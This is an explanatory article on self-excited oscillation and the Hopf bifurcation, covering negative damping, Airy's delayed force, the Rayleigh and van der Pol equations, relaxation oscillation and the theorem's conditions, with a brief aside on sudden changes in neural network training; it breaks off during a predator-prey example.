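# Self-excited oscillation and the Hopf bifurcation as a model of sudden onset

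## How can a steady wind keep a structure shaking?

Self-excited oscillation, or self-oscillation, is vibration powered by a steady source of energy, in which the motion itself controls the timing of the push. Examples include power lines galloping in a winter wind, violin strings under the bow, the human voice and the heartbeat. Many such systems stay still until some condition, such as wind speed, passes a particular value, and then begin to move in a regular rhythm. Mathematicians call a qualitative change at such a threshold a bifurcation. In the Hopf bifurcation, the standard model of how self-excited oscillation begins, a state of rest becomes unstable and a repeating motion appears.

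A steady wind has no rhythm, so it is not obvious how it could make a structure vibrate. A constant force, however strong, does as much work against the motion as with it over a full cycle of vibration. It therefore shifts the structure's resting position but adds no net energy to the vibration about that position. Jenkins writes in *Self-oscillation* (2011) that nobody asked how steady power can yield periodic motion in Newtonian mechanics until the nineteenth century, and that most physics textbooks still omit the answer.

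### The energy account of one cycle

The simplest vibrating structure is a mass on a spring with some friction. If x is its displacement, x′ its velocity and x″ its acceleration, then

m x″ + c x′ + k x = 0

where m is the mass, k the stiffness of the spring and c the damping coefficient, which gives the strength of the friction. Without friction the mass would vibrate at its natural frequency, ω₀ = √(k/m) in radians per second. The damping ratio, ζ = c / (2√(km)), compares the friction with the smallest amount that would let the mass creep back to rest without overshooting. Most structures that cause trouble have a damping ratio far below 1.

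Multiplying the equation by the velocity turns it into a statement about energy: the sum of kinetic and spring energy falls at the rate c x′². For a vibration of amplitude A and frequency ω, adding this up over one cycle gives

energy lost per cycle = π c ω A²

A structure of mass m vibrating at angular frequency ω with amplitude A stores energy ½ m ω² A². If it is lightly damped, it loses a fraction of about 4πζ of that energy in each cycle, where ζ is the damping ratio, or roughly 12 percent when ζ is 0.01. Living tissue loses far more. In *How can vocal folds oscillate with a limited mucosal wave?*, Titze (2022) modelled a vocal fold as a mass of 0.3 grams with a stiffness of 3 newtons per centimetre and a damping ratio of 0.1, which gives a natural frequency of 159 cycles per second. Without an air stream, the amplitude would fall by nearly half in every cycle, and after ten cycles, or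 about 63 milliseconds, less than 1/500 of the original amplitude would remain. To sustain a note, the air stream must replace the lost energy in every cycle, more than a hundred times a second.

Only some forces can replace it. Den Hartog (1947), in *Mechanical Vibrations*, worked out what happens when a force P₀ sin(ωt + φ) acts on a motion x₀ sin ωt. The angle φ is the phase, the part of a cycle by which the force runs ahead of the displacement. The work over one cycle is

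W = π P₀ x₀ sin φ

A force in step with the displacement (φ = 0) does no net work, because the energy it adds on the way out is removed on the return. It acts like a change in the spring's stiffness. The force does the most work when it leads the displacement by a quarter of a cycle, because the velocity has the same lead and the two are then in step.

Suppose, then, that the surroundings exert a force b x′ on the mass, proportional to its velocity and in the same direction. This force supplies π b ω A² per cycle, and the equation of motion becomes

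m x″ + (c − b) x′ + k x = 0

If b is larger than c, the coefficient of the velocity is negative, which engineers call negative damping. Energy gain and loss both grow with the square of the amplitude, so which is larger doesn't depend on the size of the initial disturbance. Even a slight tremor grows exponentially, by the same factor in every cycle. The energy must come from the surroundings, and Den Hartog's examples of sources include a reservoir of steam, the torque of an engine and a steady wind.

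A violin shows how a steady pull can produce the required kind of force. Friction between the rosined bow and the string falls as the sliding speed rises, and the bow always moves faster than the string. When the string moves with the bow, the sliding speed is low, so friction is large and pushes the string along. When the string moves back, the sliding speed is high, so the friction opposing its motion is smaller. The string therefore gains more energy moving with the bow than it loses moving back, even though the player's arm moves at constant speed.

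Dry friction can also keep a large structure shaking. Den Hartog describes a drawbridge that lost one of its towers to metal fatigue after about a year in service. When engineers raised and lowered the half still standing, the whole structure shook violently about six times during one lift. The bearing under the huge concrete counterweight had squeezed out its grease and run dry. Fitting grease cups and inspecting them every day solved the problem.

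Wind can keep a structure shaking without this sort of friction. A cable moving downward meets the air at a slightly different angle from a cable at rest, so the force of a steady wind on it depends on its velocity. This effect can increase or reduce the damping, depending on the cable's shape.

### What sets the frequency?

Self-excited oscillation is a different process from resonance, although popular accounts often attribute every large vibration to resonance. One can distinguish them by what sets the frequency and whether the energy source has to vary in time.

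In forced resonance, the source has its own frequency, and the structure ends up moving at that frequency. The motion is large only if the source's frequency is near the structure's natural frequency. A tuned force of fixed strength, acting on an oscillator without friction, adds the same amount to the amplitude in each cycle, so the amplitude grows linearly. In a self-excited oscillator, the force grows with the motion, so the amplitude grows exponentially.

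Parametric resonance is harder to distinguish from self-excitation by its growth, because both grow exponentially. In parametric resonance, something outside the system varies one of the system's properties, such as its stiffness or length. Jenkins analyses a pendulum whose string passes up through a hole to a small wheel on a motor. The wheel pulls the string in as the bob passes the lowest point, where the tension is greatest, and lets it out near the ends of the swing, where the tension is least, so the motor does net work on the bob. The effect depends on an external rhythm that has to be tuned to the pendulum. It is strongest when the wheel turns at twice the pendulum's frequency, and it vanishes if the wheel stops.

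The source that drives a self-excited oscillator may be perfectly steady and doesn't have to be tuned to it. The oscillator determines the frequency, which is usually close to its natural frequency. A violinist who draws the bow faster, for example, gets the same note, only louder. When the negative damping is large compared with the spring force, a different mechanism within the system sets the frequency, which no longer matches the natural frequency, but the source still doesn't need to be rhythmic.

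Den Hartog distinguished self-excited from forced vibration by asking whether the alternating force would continue if the vibrating part were held still. Clamping the piston of a steam engine also stops the valves, so the steam no longer pushes first one way and then the other, which makes the engine's motion self-excited. An unbalanced spinning disk undergoes forced vibration, because the imbalance keeps rotating and producing an alternating force even when two firm bearings prevent the disk from shaking.

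A steady wind can produce either forced or self-excited oscillation, and clamping the structure helps tell them apart. Air flowing past a thin wire sheds eddies from alternate sides at a frequency of about 0.2 v/d, where v is the wind speed and d is the wire's diameter. For a wire one millimetre thick, that is about 1,000 cycles per second in a wind of 5 metres per second, and about 1,200 in a wind of 6 metres per second. The aeolian harp, a set of strings sounded by the wind, rings loudly only when this frequency is near one of a string's natural frequencies. Jenkins classes the harp as a forced resonator because the string's motion has no appreciable effect on the eddies, which continue at the same frequency when the string is clamped. But the eddies are a self-excited oscillation of the air, so the classification depends on whether the system is defined to include the air.

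### Airy's delayed force

The earliest mathematical treatment of self-excited oscillation that Jenkins could find is a short 1830 paper, "On Certain Conditions under which a Perpetual Motion is Possible", by George Biddell Airy, later Britain's Astronomer Royal. Airy was writing about the human voice. Robert Willis had experimented with a flexible membrane at the end of a tube and found that a steady current of air pushes the membrane toward a certain position from either side, as a spring would. But a springlike force alone cannot sustain a sound. Airy explained why in a passage that Gould (1928) reprints in *The Wheel of Orffyreus 2*. If the force depends only on the membrane's current position, the membrane returns to each position no faster than before, and friction soon stops it.

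Willis's suggestion was that the air takes time to adjust. Airy put this into an equation by letting part of the restoring force depend on where the membrane was a moment earlier:

q″(t) = −a q(t) − b q(t − τ)

Here q is the displacement, a and b measure the immediate and the delayed parts of the force per unit of mass, and τ is the delay. The energy account from above shows what the delay does. For a vibration of amplitude A and frequency ω, the delayed force splits into a part in step with the displacement, which does no net work, and a part in step with the velocity, which supplies

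energy gained per cycle, per unit of mass = π b A² sin(ωτ)

With no delay, the gain is zero. It is positive for any delay shorter than half a cycle, greatest at a quarter of a cycle, and negative just beyond half a cycle, where the delayed force works against the motion. Airy derived the same condition for growth using an approximation that holds when b is much smaller than a. For very short delays, the delayed term reduces to ordinary negative damping with coefficient bτ.

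Airy's equation has no friction, but Titze's figures for the vocal fold allow a rough estimate of how much delayed force is needed to sustain a voice. To overcome a damping ratio of 0.1, the delayed part of the force would have to be at least a fifth as strong as the immediate part, even at the best possible delay of about 1.6 milliseconds.

The model left out much of the physiology. Jenkins points out that neither Willis nor Airy described the air flow in any detail, and that Airy never justified a fixed delay or tied a, b and τ to the dimensions of the tube. Later work kept the principle but placed the delay elsewhere. In Titze's account, much of it lies in the tissue. A wave runs up the inner surface of each fold, so the lower edge moves ahead of the upper edge. The gap between the folds narrows upward while they open and widens upward while they close, and the air pushes harder while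 they open. Titze states that this mechanism gives the folds no net energy if the delay is zero. In the simulations, with a wide airway above the folds, the folds vibrated readily when the wave travelled at 2 metres per second. They did not vibrate above 8 metres per second, where the two edges move almost together. The inertia of the air above the folds can also supply energy, because it raises the pressure while the flow is increasing and lowers it while the flow is decreasing. With a narrower airway, this was enough to sustain vibration even at a wave speed of 12 metres per second, though the folds took about 0.15 seconds to reach a steady state.

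The same reasoning ruled out a rival theory. In the mid-twentieth century, Van den Berg proposed that lung pressure forces the vocal folds apart and that the low pressure of fast-moving air then sucks them together. But *Biophysical aspects of mechanotransduction in cells and their physiological/biological implications* explains that the suction acts during both opening and closing, so it removes as much energy in one half of the cycle as it adds in the other. The theory lacked a difference between the two halves. *Biophysics of Voice Onset*, an overview of research on how voicing begins, finds that difference from the earliest cycles, when the pressure between the folds leads their opening and is higher while they part than while they close.

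Airy hoped that the law would prove "not unfruitful in practical applications", but his paper was forgotten. According to *Analytical solution of the Sommerfeld-Page equation* (2023), equations with delays drew wide attention only after 1940, when engineers had to stabilize ships and steer them automatically.

### Where the decay rate changes sign

An equilibrium is a state in which all forces balance, so that a system placed exactly there stays there. Whether it is stable depends on what becomes of small disturbances. For the mass on a spring, one tries a solution of the form e^(λt) and finds that λ must satisfy

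m λ² + c λ + k = 0

The two solutions are the eigenvalues of the equilibrium. With light damping they form a complex pair, σ ± iω. The real part σ is the growth rate, here −c/(2m), and the imaginary part ω is the frequency. Disturbances die out if σ is negative and grow if it is positive.

If the wind reduces the damping in proportion to its speed U, c becomes c − βU for some constant β. The wind speed is then a control parameter, a quantity that one varies while watching the response. The growth rate, (βU − c)/(2m), passes through zero at the critical value U = c/β. Real structures can come close to this rule. Green and Unruh report in *Tacoma Bridge Failure* that, in wind-tunnel tests after the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940, the damping changed sign at a critical wind speed and then fell further in proportion to the wind speed.

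A hypothetical mast sways once per second, with a damping ratio of 0.005 in still air and a critical wind speed of 10 metres per second. In a wind of 5 metres per second, a disturbance shrinks to about a third of its size in roughly a minute. At 9 metres per second, the same decay takes more than five minutes. At 11 metres per second, the disturbance grows threefold in about the same time. The mast sways at practically the same frequency at all three speeds, but the small increase from 9 to 11 metres per second changes its net damping from slightly positive to slightly negative.

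This instability differs from toppling because its frequency stays well away from zero. If the stiffness k turns negative instead of the damping, one eigenvalue is a positive real number, and the structure moves off to one side without vibrating. Den Hartog calls this static instability, and calls growing vibration dynamic instability. A structure with many moving parts has many eigenvalues, and it is unstable if any one of them has a positive real part. Jenkins notes that William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) and Peter Guthrie Tait found unstable solutions in their 1867 textbook but dismissed them as unphysical perpetual motion. They had not considered that energy could come from outside.

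Lung pressure can drive the voice as a steady wind drives a structure. *Mechanism of and Threshold Biomechanical Conditions for Falsetto Voice Onset* treats the vocal fold as a mass, spring and damper whose effective damping turns negative at a threshold pressure. In *Visualization of system dynamics using phasegrams*, the simulated voice began to sound at 1.17 kilopascals, a little over one percent of atmospheric pressure. Besides pressure, *Exploring nonlinear phenomena in animal vocalizations through oscillator theory* lists muscle tension, vocal tract shape and tissue properties as possible control parameters. A change in any of these can move an animal's call across a bifurcation.

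### The same question for neural networks

Sudden changes in artificial neural networks could also be onsets of the kind described here. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves the weights a step the opposite way. The learning rate scales the size of the step. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on new examples. Gradient descent can come to rest at an equilibrium, and an engineer can turn up the learning rate much as one turns up the wind in a wind tunnel. A steep change in a trained model's loss, abilities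 or conduct is not enough to establish an onset of this kind, since a quantity can rise steeply without any equilibrium losing its stability. One would have to identify the resting state and the control parameter, and show that a growth rate changes sign at the critical value.

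## What stops the growth once damping is negative?

Constant negative damping would make a vibration grow forever. In a wind of 11 metres per second, the hypothetical mast's sway triples about every six minutes, so a sway of one millimetre would reach about 80 metres within an hour. Real structures either break or settle into a vibration of limited size. As Jenkins notes, a linear equation, in which every force is proportional to displacement or velocity, can show that rest is unstable but can't give the size of the final motion. Calculating that size requires including a force that doesn't grow in proportion to the motion.

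Two equations, one from the study of sound and the other from early radio, are the standard models of this limit. In both, damping is negative for small motions and positive for large ones.

### Rayleigh and maintained vibrations

In *On Maintained Vibrations* (1883), the British physicist Lord Rayleigh asked how vibrations can persist despite friction. His examples of self-excited vibration included organ pipes and harmonium reeds maintained by wind, singing flames maintained by heat, violin strings maintained by friction, clock pendulums, and electromagnetic tuning forks. According to Brown University's *van der Pol Equations*, Rayleigh was modelling a clarinet reed, but the 1883 paper doesn't mention a clarinet and is mostly about parametric resonance.

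Rayleigh added a term with the cube of the velocity to the ordinary equation of a damped vibration:

θ″ + κ θ′ + κ₃ (θ′)³ + n² θ = 0

Here θ is the displacement, n is the natural frequency, κ is the ordinary damping coefficient and κ₃ is the strength of the added term. Every vibration dies out if κ and κ₃ are both positive, and grows without limit if both are negative. The useful case is κ negative and κ₃ positive, where small vibrations grow and large ones shrink until they reach the same amplitude. With the signs reversed, a steady vibration is possible but unstable, which matters for onsets that come with a jump. Rayleigh proposed the cubic term to give an idea of what happens, and did not derive it from the mechanics of any particular instrument.

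With units of time and displacement that make n and κ₃ equal to 1, and with m in place of −κ, this becomes the usual form of Rayleigh's equation:

y″ − (m − y′²) y′ + y = 0

From here on, m is the strength of the negative damping, not a mass. It is the control parameter, and its critical value is zero. It equals minus twice the net damping ratio, so the mast has m = 0.001 in a wind of 11 metres per second and m = 0.01 in a wind of 20 metres per second.

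### Van der Pol and the vacuum tube

The Dutch physicist Balthasar van der Pol worked on radio circuits at the electronics company Philips. His 1934 paper *The Nonlinear Theory of Electric Oscillations*, published in the proceedings of the Institute of Radio Engineers, reviews work he had begun by 1920. His circuit contained a triode, a vacuum tube in which the voltage on a wire grid controls the current reaching a plate called the anode. A coil and a capacitor set the circuit's natural frequency, as a spring and a mass do for a mechanical vibration. A second coil fed part of the oscillation back to the grid. With enough feedback, the tube delivered more energy from its steady supply than the rest of the circuit consumed.

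The current through the tube can't keep rising in proportion to the voltage, so the graph of one against the other bends. Van der Pol approximated the bend with a cubic curve, i = −αv + γv³, where v and i are the departures of the anode voltage and current from their resting values. With a coil of inductance L, a capacitor of capacitance C and a load of resistance R, the circuit obeys

C v″ − (α − 1/R − 3γv²) v′ + v/L = 0

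For small voltages, the tube acts as a negative resistance and feeds the oscillation. For large ones, the term 3γv² outweighs the gain, and the total resistance becomes positive. Suitable units of time and voltage reduce the equation to

x″ − (m − x²) x′ + x = 0

where m = (α − 1/R)√(L/C). An engineer can raise m through zero by strengthening the feedback.

The only visible difference from Rayleigh's equation is that the damping depends on the displacement, x, instead of the velocity, y′. The two are in fact versions of the same equation. Differentiating Rayleigh's equation once gives

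y‴ − (m − 3y′²) y″ + y′ = 0

This equation contains y only through its derivatives. Substituting x = √3 y′ and multiplying by √3 turns it into van der Pol's equation. A solution of either equation therefore gives a solution of the other, where Rayleigh's velocity y′ corresponds to van der Pol's displacement x.

### Balancing the energy of one cycle

For small m, the damping changes the motion very little within a single cycle, so x is close to A cos t. The amplitude A can then be found from the energy account. The negative damping supplies the same amount as in the linear case, and the x² term removes an amount that grows much faster with amplitude:

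energy gained per cycle = π m A²

energy lost per cycle = π A⁴ / 4

The loss grows as the fourth power because the extra damping is proportional to the square of the displacement, and the power it removes is also proportional to the square of the velocity. Gain and loss are equal when

A = 2√m

The steady amplitude is 0.2 for m = 0.01 and 0.4 for m = 0.04, so quadrupling the negative damping only doubles the amplitude. In Rayleigh's equation, the same calculation gives 2√(m/3), or about 0.115 and 0.231. These values are smaller by a factor of √3 because the two equations are related by the substitution x = √3 y′.

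The balance is also stable. At m = 0.01, a vibration of amplitude 0.1 gains four times as much energy as it loses in each cycle, so it grows. A vibration of amplitude 0.4 loses four times as much as it gains, so it shrinks. The steady motion between them is a limit cycle, an isolated repeating motion that nearby motions approach or leave. Here they approach it from both sides. An undamped pendulum has no limit cycle, because it can keep swinging at any amplitude and a push moves it to another amplitude.

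During the steady motion, the damping changes sign as the oscillator swings. It is positive whenever x is beyond √m in either direction, which is two-thirds of the time at an amplitude of 2√m. The oscillator still gains as much energy as it loses over each cycle, because it moves fastest near the middle of its swing, where the damping is negative, and the power supplied depends on the square of the speed.

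To find how quickly the vibration reaches this state, van der Pol let the amplitude vary slowly from cycle to cycle. In the units used here, the result is

A′ = (A/8)(4m − A²)

A small vibration at first grows exponentially at the rate m/2, as linear theory predicts, and then levels off. Just past the critical value, the vibration is small and slow to develop. Starting from an amplitude of 0.01, it takes about 130 cycles to come within 5 percent of its final size when m = 0.01, and about 38 when m = 0.04.

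These results depend on the motion being nearly sinusoidal, which it is when m is small. At m = 0.04, the largest correction is a component at three times the main frequency, with about half a percent of the main amplitude.

### Why the textbook amplitude is always 2

Most textbooks write van der Pol's equation in a different form:

x″ − m(1 − x²) x′ + x = 0

Here the energy gained per cycle is again π m A², but the energy lost is π m A⁴/4. When the two are equal, m cancels, so the steady amplitude is close to 2 for every small positive m. Taken literally, this would mean that a full-size oscillation appears as soon as m passes zero.

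The apparent jump comes from the choice of units. Dividing the displacement in the earlier form by √m gives the textbook form, so the textbook unit of length is √m, which shrinks to zero as m does. An amplitude of 2 in the textbook form is therefore 2√m in the earlier one. The rescaling also makes the nonlinear term proportional to m, so it vanishes together with the negative damping. At m = 0 no term remains to set the amplitude, and when m is negative, both terms have the opposite sign.

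| Value of m | x″ − (m − x²)x′ + x = 0 | x″ − m(1 − x²)x′ + x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | Every vibration dies out | Vibrations below about 2 die out; larger ones grow without limit |
| 0 | Every vibration dies out, ever more slowly | A vibration of any size persists |
| 0.01 | Steady amplitude 0.2 | Steady amplitude 2 |
| 0.04 | Steady amplitude 0.4 | Steady amplitude 2 |

In van der Pol's own circuit, the amplitude in volts is √(4(α − 1/R)/(3γ)), which rises gradually from zero with the square root of the net gain. The textbook form is convenient for studying the shape of the oscillation at a given m, but the earlier form is better for studying its onset. Growth with the square root of the distance past the critical value is typical of the soft form of the Hopf bifurcation.

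### Relaxation oscillation

When m is large, the energy account fails because the damping changes the motion drastically within a single cycle. Van der Pol solved the textbook equation graphically for m = 0.1, 1 and 10. At m = 0.1, a nearly sinusoidal oscillation built up over many cycles. At m = 10, the oscillation reached its final size after one cycle and was far from sinusoidal. The displacement fell slowly from 2 to 1, dropped suddenly to −2, rose slowly to −1 and jumped back to 2. Van der Pol called this a relaxation oscillation.

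The slow drift occurs where the damping is positive. Between x = 2 and x = 1 it is so strong that the acceleration hardly matters, and the equation reduces approximately to

x′ = −x / (m(x² − 1))

This motion is slower when m is larger. At x = 1 the damping reaches zero and then turns negative, and the displacement changes faster and faster.

A second quantity, w = x′ − m(x − x³/3), determines where the jump ends. The textbook equation implies that w′ = −x, so w barely changes during a fast jump. Just before and just after the jump, x′ is small compared with m, so x − x³/3 has nearly the same value at both ends. The jump starts near x = 1, where that value is 2/3, and the only other displacement that gives 2/3 is −2. The jump therefore ends near x = −2, where the damping is strongly positive again and the slow drift resumes.

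Almost the whole period goes into the two drifts. Integrating the approximate equation from 2 to 1 gives a time of m(3/2 − ln 2), and doubling it gives

period ≈ (3 − 2 ln 2) m ≈ 1.61m

Delta College's *Periodic Solutions* gives an example with m = 1000 in which the velocity rises from near zero to over 1,300 and falls back between times 1614.28 and 1614.29. Stronger negative damping makes the oscillation slower because in this equation m also multiplies the positive damping that slows the drift. The period is the same in the earlier form of the equation, where the displacement swings between about −2√m and 2√m.

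Ginoux and Letellier (2014), in *Van der Pol and the history of relaxation oscillations*, point out that Van der Pol gave the period in 1926 as approximately m, or 10 for m = 10, although his own graph shows a period of about 20. The following year he published the estimate 1.61m, which gives 16.1 for m = 10. This is still too low because it is only the leading term of an expansion for large m. The next term, about 7.01/m^(1/3), raises the estimate to 19.4.

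The name comes from "relaxation time", the time a capacitor takes to discharge through a resistor. This slow discharge sets the frequency of a relaxation oscillator, whereas the coil and the capacitor set the frequency of an ordinary radio oscillator. One of van der Pol's examples was the multivibrator, a circuit that the French physicists Henri Abraham and Eugène Bloch invented during the First World War by connecting the output of a two-stage amplifier to its input. Its period is roughly the product of a resistance and a capacitance. Van der Pol also showed that no sharp boundary separates the two kinds of oscillation. In an experiment he describes in the Institute of Radio Engineers paper, he gradually reduced the capacitance in a vacuum-tube circuit, and the trace changed smoothly from a sine wave to a series of jumps.

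### The equation before and after van der Pol

Engineers had seen such oscillations well before the triode. In 1880 the French engineer Jean-Marie-Anatole Gérard-Lescuyer connected a steadily turning dynamo to an electric motor. The motor sped up, slowed, stopped and ran backward, repeating this cycle for as long as the current flowed. Around 1900 William Duddell, who was trying to quiet London's noisy arc lamps, found that an arc on a constant supply produced a musical tone if he connected a coil and a capacitor across it. He used a keyboard and a set of capacitors to play tunes on an arc at a meeting of electrical engineers.

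According to Ginoux and Letellier, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote an equation for the singing arc in lectures in 1908, leaving the voltage across the arc as an unspecified function of the current. If that function is a cubic, the equation has Rayleigh's form. Poincaré required the arc to supply, over a full period, the energy that the rest of the circuit dissipated. He also identified the sustained oscillation with a stable closed curve of the kind he had named a "limit cycle" in the 1880s. In 1919 Paul Janet showed that the dynamo, the arc and the triode all obey the same equation, and André Blondel wrote out the triode's version. Van der Pol published his own triode equation a year later, and in 1926 he removed the physical units, which made a single equation usable for many devices. Ginoux and Letellier credit him with that last step but argue that historians have given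 him too much credit for the rest.

Van der Pol then extended the idea much further, and his lectures listed flapping flags, squeaking doors, shivering, heartbeats, epidemics and economic crises as relaxation oscillations. Some of these proposals led to real models. He and Jan van der Mark built an electrical heart from three relaxation oscillators, and Ginoux and Letellier find its traces quite convincing. Other proposals rested on little more than a resemblance, and the French physicist Yves Rocard remarked on how far van der Pol had stretched the concept. The list even included the aeolian harp, which Rayleigh had classed as self-excited but Jenkins classes as a forced resonator.

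## What is a Hopf bifurcation?

Oscillations that look alike, such as those on van der Pol's list, can begin in different ways. The Hopf bifurcation theorem gives a stricter criterion than resemblance. Its conditions concern only the equations near the state of rest, and if they hold, a small oscillation must branch off at the critical value.

### The theorem

Suppose a list of n numbers, x, describes the state of a system and changes according to

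x′ = f(x, p)

where p is the control parameter and f is smooth, meaning that one can differentiate it as often as necessary. For the mast, n is 2, since its displacement and velocity determine its later motion, and p is the wind speed. An equilibrium of this system has n eigenvalues. On a graph with real parts along the horizontal axis and imaginary parts along the vertical one, the eigenvalues of a stable equilibrium lie to the left of the vertical axis, which mathematicians call the imaginary axis. The theorem concerns a complex pair, m ± iω, that reaches this axis. From here on, m is the growth rate of small disturbances, which in van der Pol's equation is half the coefficient m.

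The conditions at the critical value are:

- The system has an equilibrium.
- One pair of eigenvalues lies on the imaginary axis, so m is zero and ω is not.
- The pair crosses the axis at nonzero speed, so the graph of m against p has a nonzero slope there.
- Every other eigenvalue has a negative real part, so all other small disturbances decay.
- The first Lyapunov coefficient, l, is not zero. This number measures how the growth rate changes as the oscillation becomes larger.

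A family of limit cycles then branches off from the equilibrium. According to Shi's *Reaction-Diffusion Models and Bifurcation Theory*, their size shrinks to zero and their period tends to 2π/ω as p approaches the critical value. In the sign convention used by the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Hopf bifurcation*, the cycle is stable and exists only for positive m if l is negative. The system then passes smoothly from rest to a small oscillation, which is called a soft or supercritical onset. If l is positive, the cycle is unstable and exists only for negative m. The onset is then hard, or subcritical, and the system can jump to a distant state.

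These conditions are less restrictive than they may seem. Kuznetsov points out in *Elements of Applied Bifurcation Theory* that, as a single parameter varies, an equilibrium typically reaches the edge of stability only when a real eigenvalue becomes zero or a complex pair reaches the imaginary axis. Systems with special properties, such as symmetry, can be exceptions.

### Poincaré, Andronov and Hopf

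Later writers forgot Poincaré's 1908 lectures on the singing arc. *Henri Poincaré et l'émergence du concept de cycle limite* (2015) recounts that historians instead credited the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Andronov with linking sustained oscillations to limit cycles in a note to the Paris Academy of Sciences on 14 October 1929. Ginoux and Petitgirard (2014), in *Poincaré's forgotten conferences on wireless telegraphy*, argue that Poincaré made the link twenty years earlier.

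Both men were describing oscillations that were already under way, not how a cycle first appears at a critical value of a parameter. Andronov had explained this for systems of two variables by 1937, in a book with Vitt and Khaikin. Eberhard Hopf extended the result to any number of variables in a paper for the 19 January 1942 session of the Saxon Academy of Sciences in Leipzig. Howard and Kopell (1976) translated it into English in *A Translation of Hopf's Original Paper*.

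Hopf wrote of the existence theorem, "I scarcely think that there is anything new", and traced its methods to Poincaré. Golubitsky and Rabinowitz report in *Commentary* that, years later, Hopf could not recall what had led to the work. They suspect it was fluid flow, because Hopf's paper mentions the regular shedding of eddies behind an obstacle in a fast enough stream. Marsden and McCracken consider "Poincaré-Andronov-Hopf bifurcation" the more accurate name.

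### The polar form

One can describe the state of a two-variable system by its distance r from the equilibrium and an angle θ. In suitable coordinates, every two-variable system that meets the conditions behaves near its equilibrium like

r′ = m r + l r³

θ′ = ω

In larger systems, the other disturbances die out and leave a motion of this kind. Van der Pol's equation for a slowly varying amplitude already has the form of the first line, with l = −1/8.

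Kuznetsov shows that terms of higher order don't alter the picture by following the motion once around the equilibrium. A state that starts at a small distance r comes back after a time of about 2π/ω, at a distance of approximately

r + (2π/ω)(m r + l r³)

A limit cycle corresponds to a distance that is unchanged after one turn around the equilibrium. The neglected terms shift the result only by amounts of order r⁴, too little to create or destroy a cycle when r and m are both small.

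Setting r′ to zero gives the size of the cycle. When l is negative and m is positive, it is

r = √(m/|l|)

Since m is nearly proportional to the distance past the critical value, the amplitude grows as the square root of that distance. An experimenter can check this by plotting the squared amplitude against the control parameter, which should give a straight line that reaches zero at the critical value. The amplitude rises very steeply at first. In a parameter range that starts at the critical value, the amplitude reaches 10 percent of its final value within the first 1 percent of the range, so coarse measurements can make a soft onset look like a jump.

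The frequency, by contrast, is nonzero from the start. The mast begins to sway about once per second, however small the sway is. Some other bifurcations produce oscillations whose period is infinitely long at onset, so measuring the period just past the critical value can rule those out. The polar form leaves out a small change in frequency, proportional to r², that may occur as the oscillation grows.

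Before the onset, the decay time of a disturbance, 1/|m|, grows without limit as m approaches zero. In a wind of 9 metres per second, the mast's sway takes just over five minutes to shrink to about a third of its size. At 9.9 it takes 53 minutes, and at 9.99 nearly nine hours. At the critical value, the decay is no longer exponential. If l is −1, a disturbance of 0.1 takes 150 units of time to halve and another 600 to halve again. Past the critical value, small deviations from the new cycle shrink at the rate 2m, so recovery becomes faster again as m grows.

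Of these three signatures, only the square-root growth distinguishes a soft onset from a hard one. Slow decay and a finite frequency depend only on the eigenvalues, so they occur in both.

### What fails without each condition

If a real eigenvalue reaches zero, instead of a complex pair reaching the imaginary axis, there need not be any oscillation, and the equilibrium can disappear. Kuznetsov's example is x′ = p + x². When p is −0.01, it has a stable equilibrium at −0.1 and an unstable one at 0.1. The two merge when p reaches zero and vanish when p is positive, after which x always increases. Mathematicians call this a fold bifurcation.

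The condition on crossing speed is needed because a growth rate can otherwise touch zero and turn back. In r′ = −p² r − r³, the growth rate is zero at p = 0 and negative on both sides, so no cycle appears. In r′ = p² r − r³, the rest state is unstable and surrounded by a stable cycle on both sides of p = 0. The cycle's amplitude is |p|, so it grows linearly with distance from p = 0 rather than as the square root.

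If another eigenvalue has a positive real part, the cycle still exists, but disturbances in another direction carry the system away from it, so nobody would see it in an experiment. Another eigenvalue on the imaginary axis is a more serious problem, because the proof that the cycle exists may then fail. Golubitsky and Langford (1981), in *Classification and Unfoldings of Degenerate Hopf Bifurcations*, assume that no other eigenvalue is a whole-number multiple of iω, including zero, because those frequencies can interact with the new oscillation.

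Shi gives a way to check whether a system of three variables has a purely imaginary pair of eigenvalues without solving for them. The eigenvalues satisfy a cubic equation, λ³ + a₁λ² + a₂λ + a₃ = 0. When a₁ and a₃ are positive and a₁a₂ = a₃, they are ±i√a₂ and −a₁. In the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection, this happens at a driving parameter of 24.74 with the usual values of the other constants. The imaginary pair is then ±9.62i and the remaining eigenvalue is −13.67, so a disturbance in the remaining direction decays well within one cycle.

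Periodic motions exist whatever the value of l. Hopf proved this in one theorem and used a number equivalent to l only in a second theorem, on stability. But if l is zero, the periodic motions may be of little use. In a purely linear oscillator, they occur only at the critical value, where they can have any size, and none is a limit cycle. The textbook form of van der Pol's equation has the same problem, because its l is also zero at the critical value.

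Golubitsky and Langford warn that when l is close to but not exactly zero, the theorem holds only in a neighbourhood too small to be of practical use. In r′ = m r − 0.01r³ − r⁵, for instance, the square-root law gives an amplitude of 0.01 at m = 0.000001, correct to within one percent. At m = 0.01 it gives 1, but the actual amplitude is 0.31 because the fifth-order term dominates the cubic term.

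The square-root law depends on f being smooth, which it isn't for some real structures. Drag that grows with the square of the speed and always opposes the motion removes energy in proportion to the cube of the amplitude. Balancing this loss against negative damping gives an amplitude proportional to m, not to its square root. Such a structure can still begin to oscillate gently.

### Computing the first Lyapunov coefficient

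To find l, one shifts and rescales a two-variable system so that at the critical value it reads

x′ = −ωy + F(x, y)

y′ = ωx + G(x, y)

where F and G contain only terms of second order and higher. Then

16 l = F_xxx + F_xyy + G_xxy + G_yyy + (1/ω) [F_xy(F_xx + F_yy) − G_xy(G_xx + G_yy) − F_xx G_xx + F_yy G_yy]

Here F_xy is the derivative of F with respect to x and then y at the equilibrium, and the other subscripts follow the same pattern. Kuznetsov credits Bautin with the first explicit formula for a general two-variable system, in 1949. Other texts multiply l by a positive factor, which doesn't affect its sign.

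Third-order derivatives appear individually in the formula, while second-order derivatives appear only as products of two. A second-order term's direct effect on the amplitude averages to zero over a cycle, but the term makes the oscillation lopsided by adding a constant shift and a component at twice the frequency. Second-order terms also combine these additions with the original oscillation, and the result includes a force at the original frequency. This force is proportional to r³, like that from a third-order term.

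Kuznetsov's worked example is a model of prey, u, and predators, v:

u′ = b u(1 − u) − c u v/(a + u)

v′ = −d v + c u v/(a + u)

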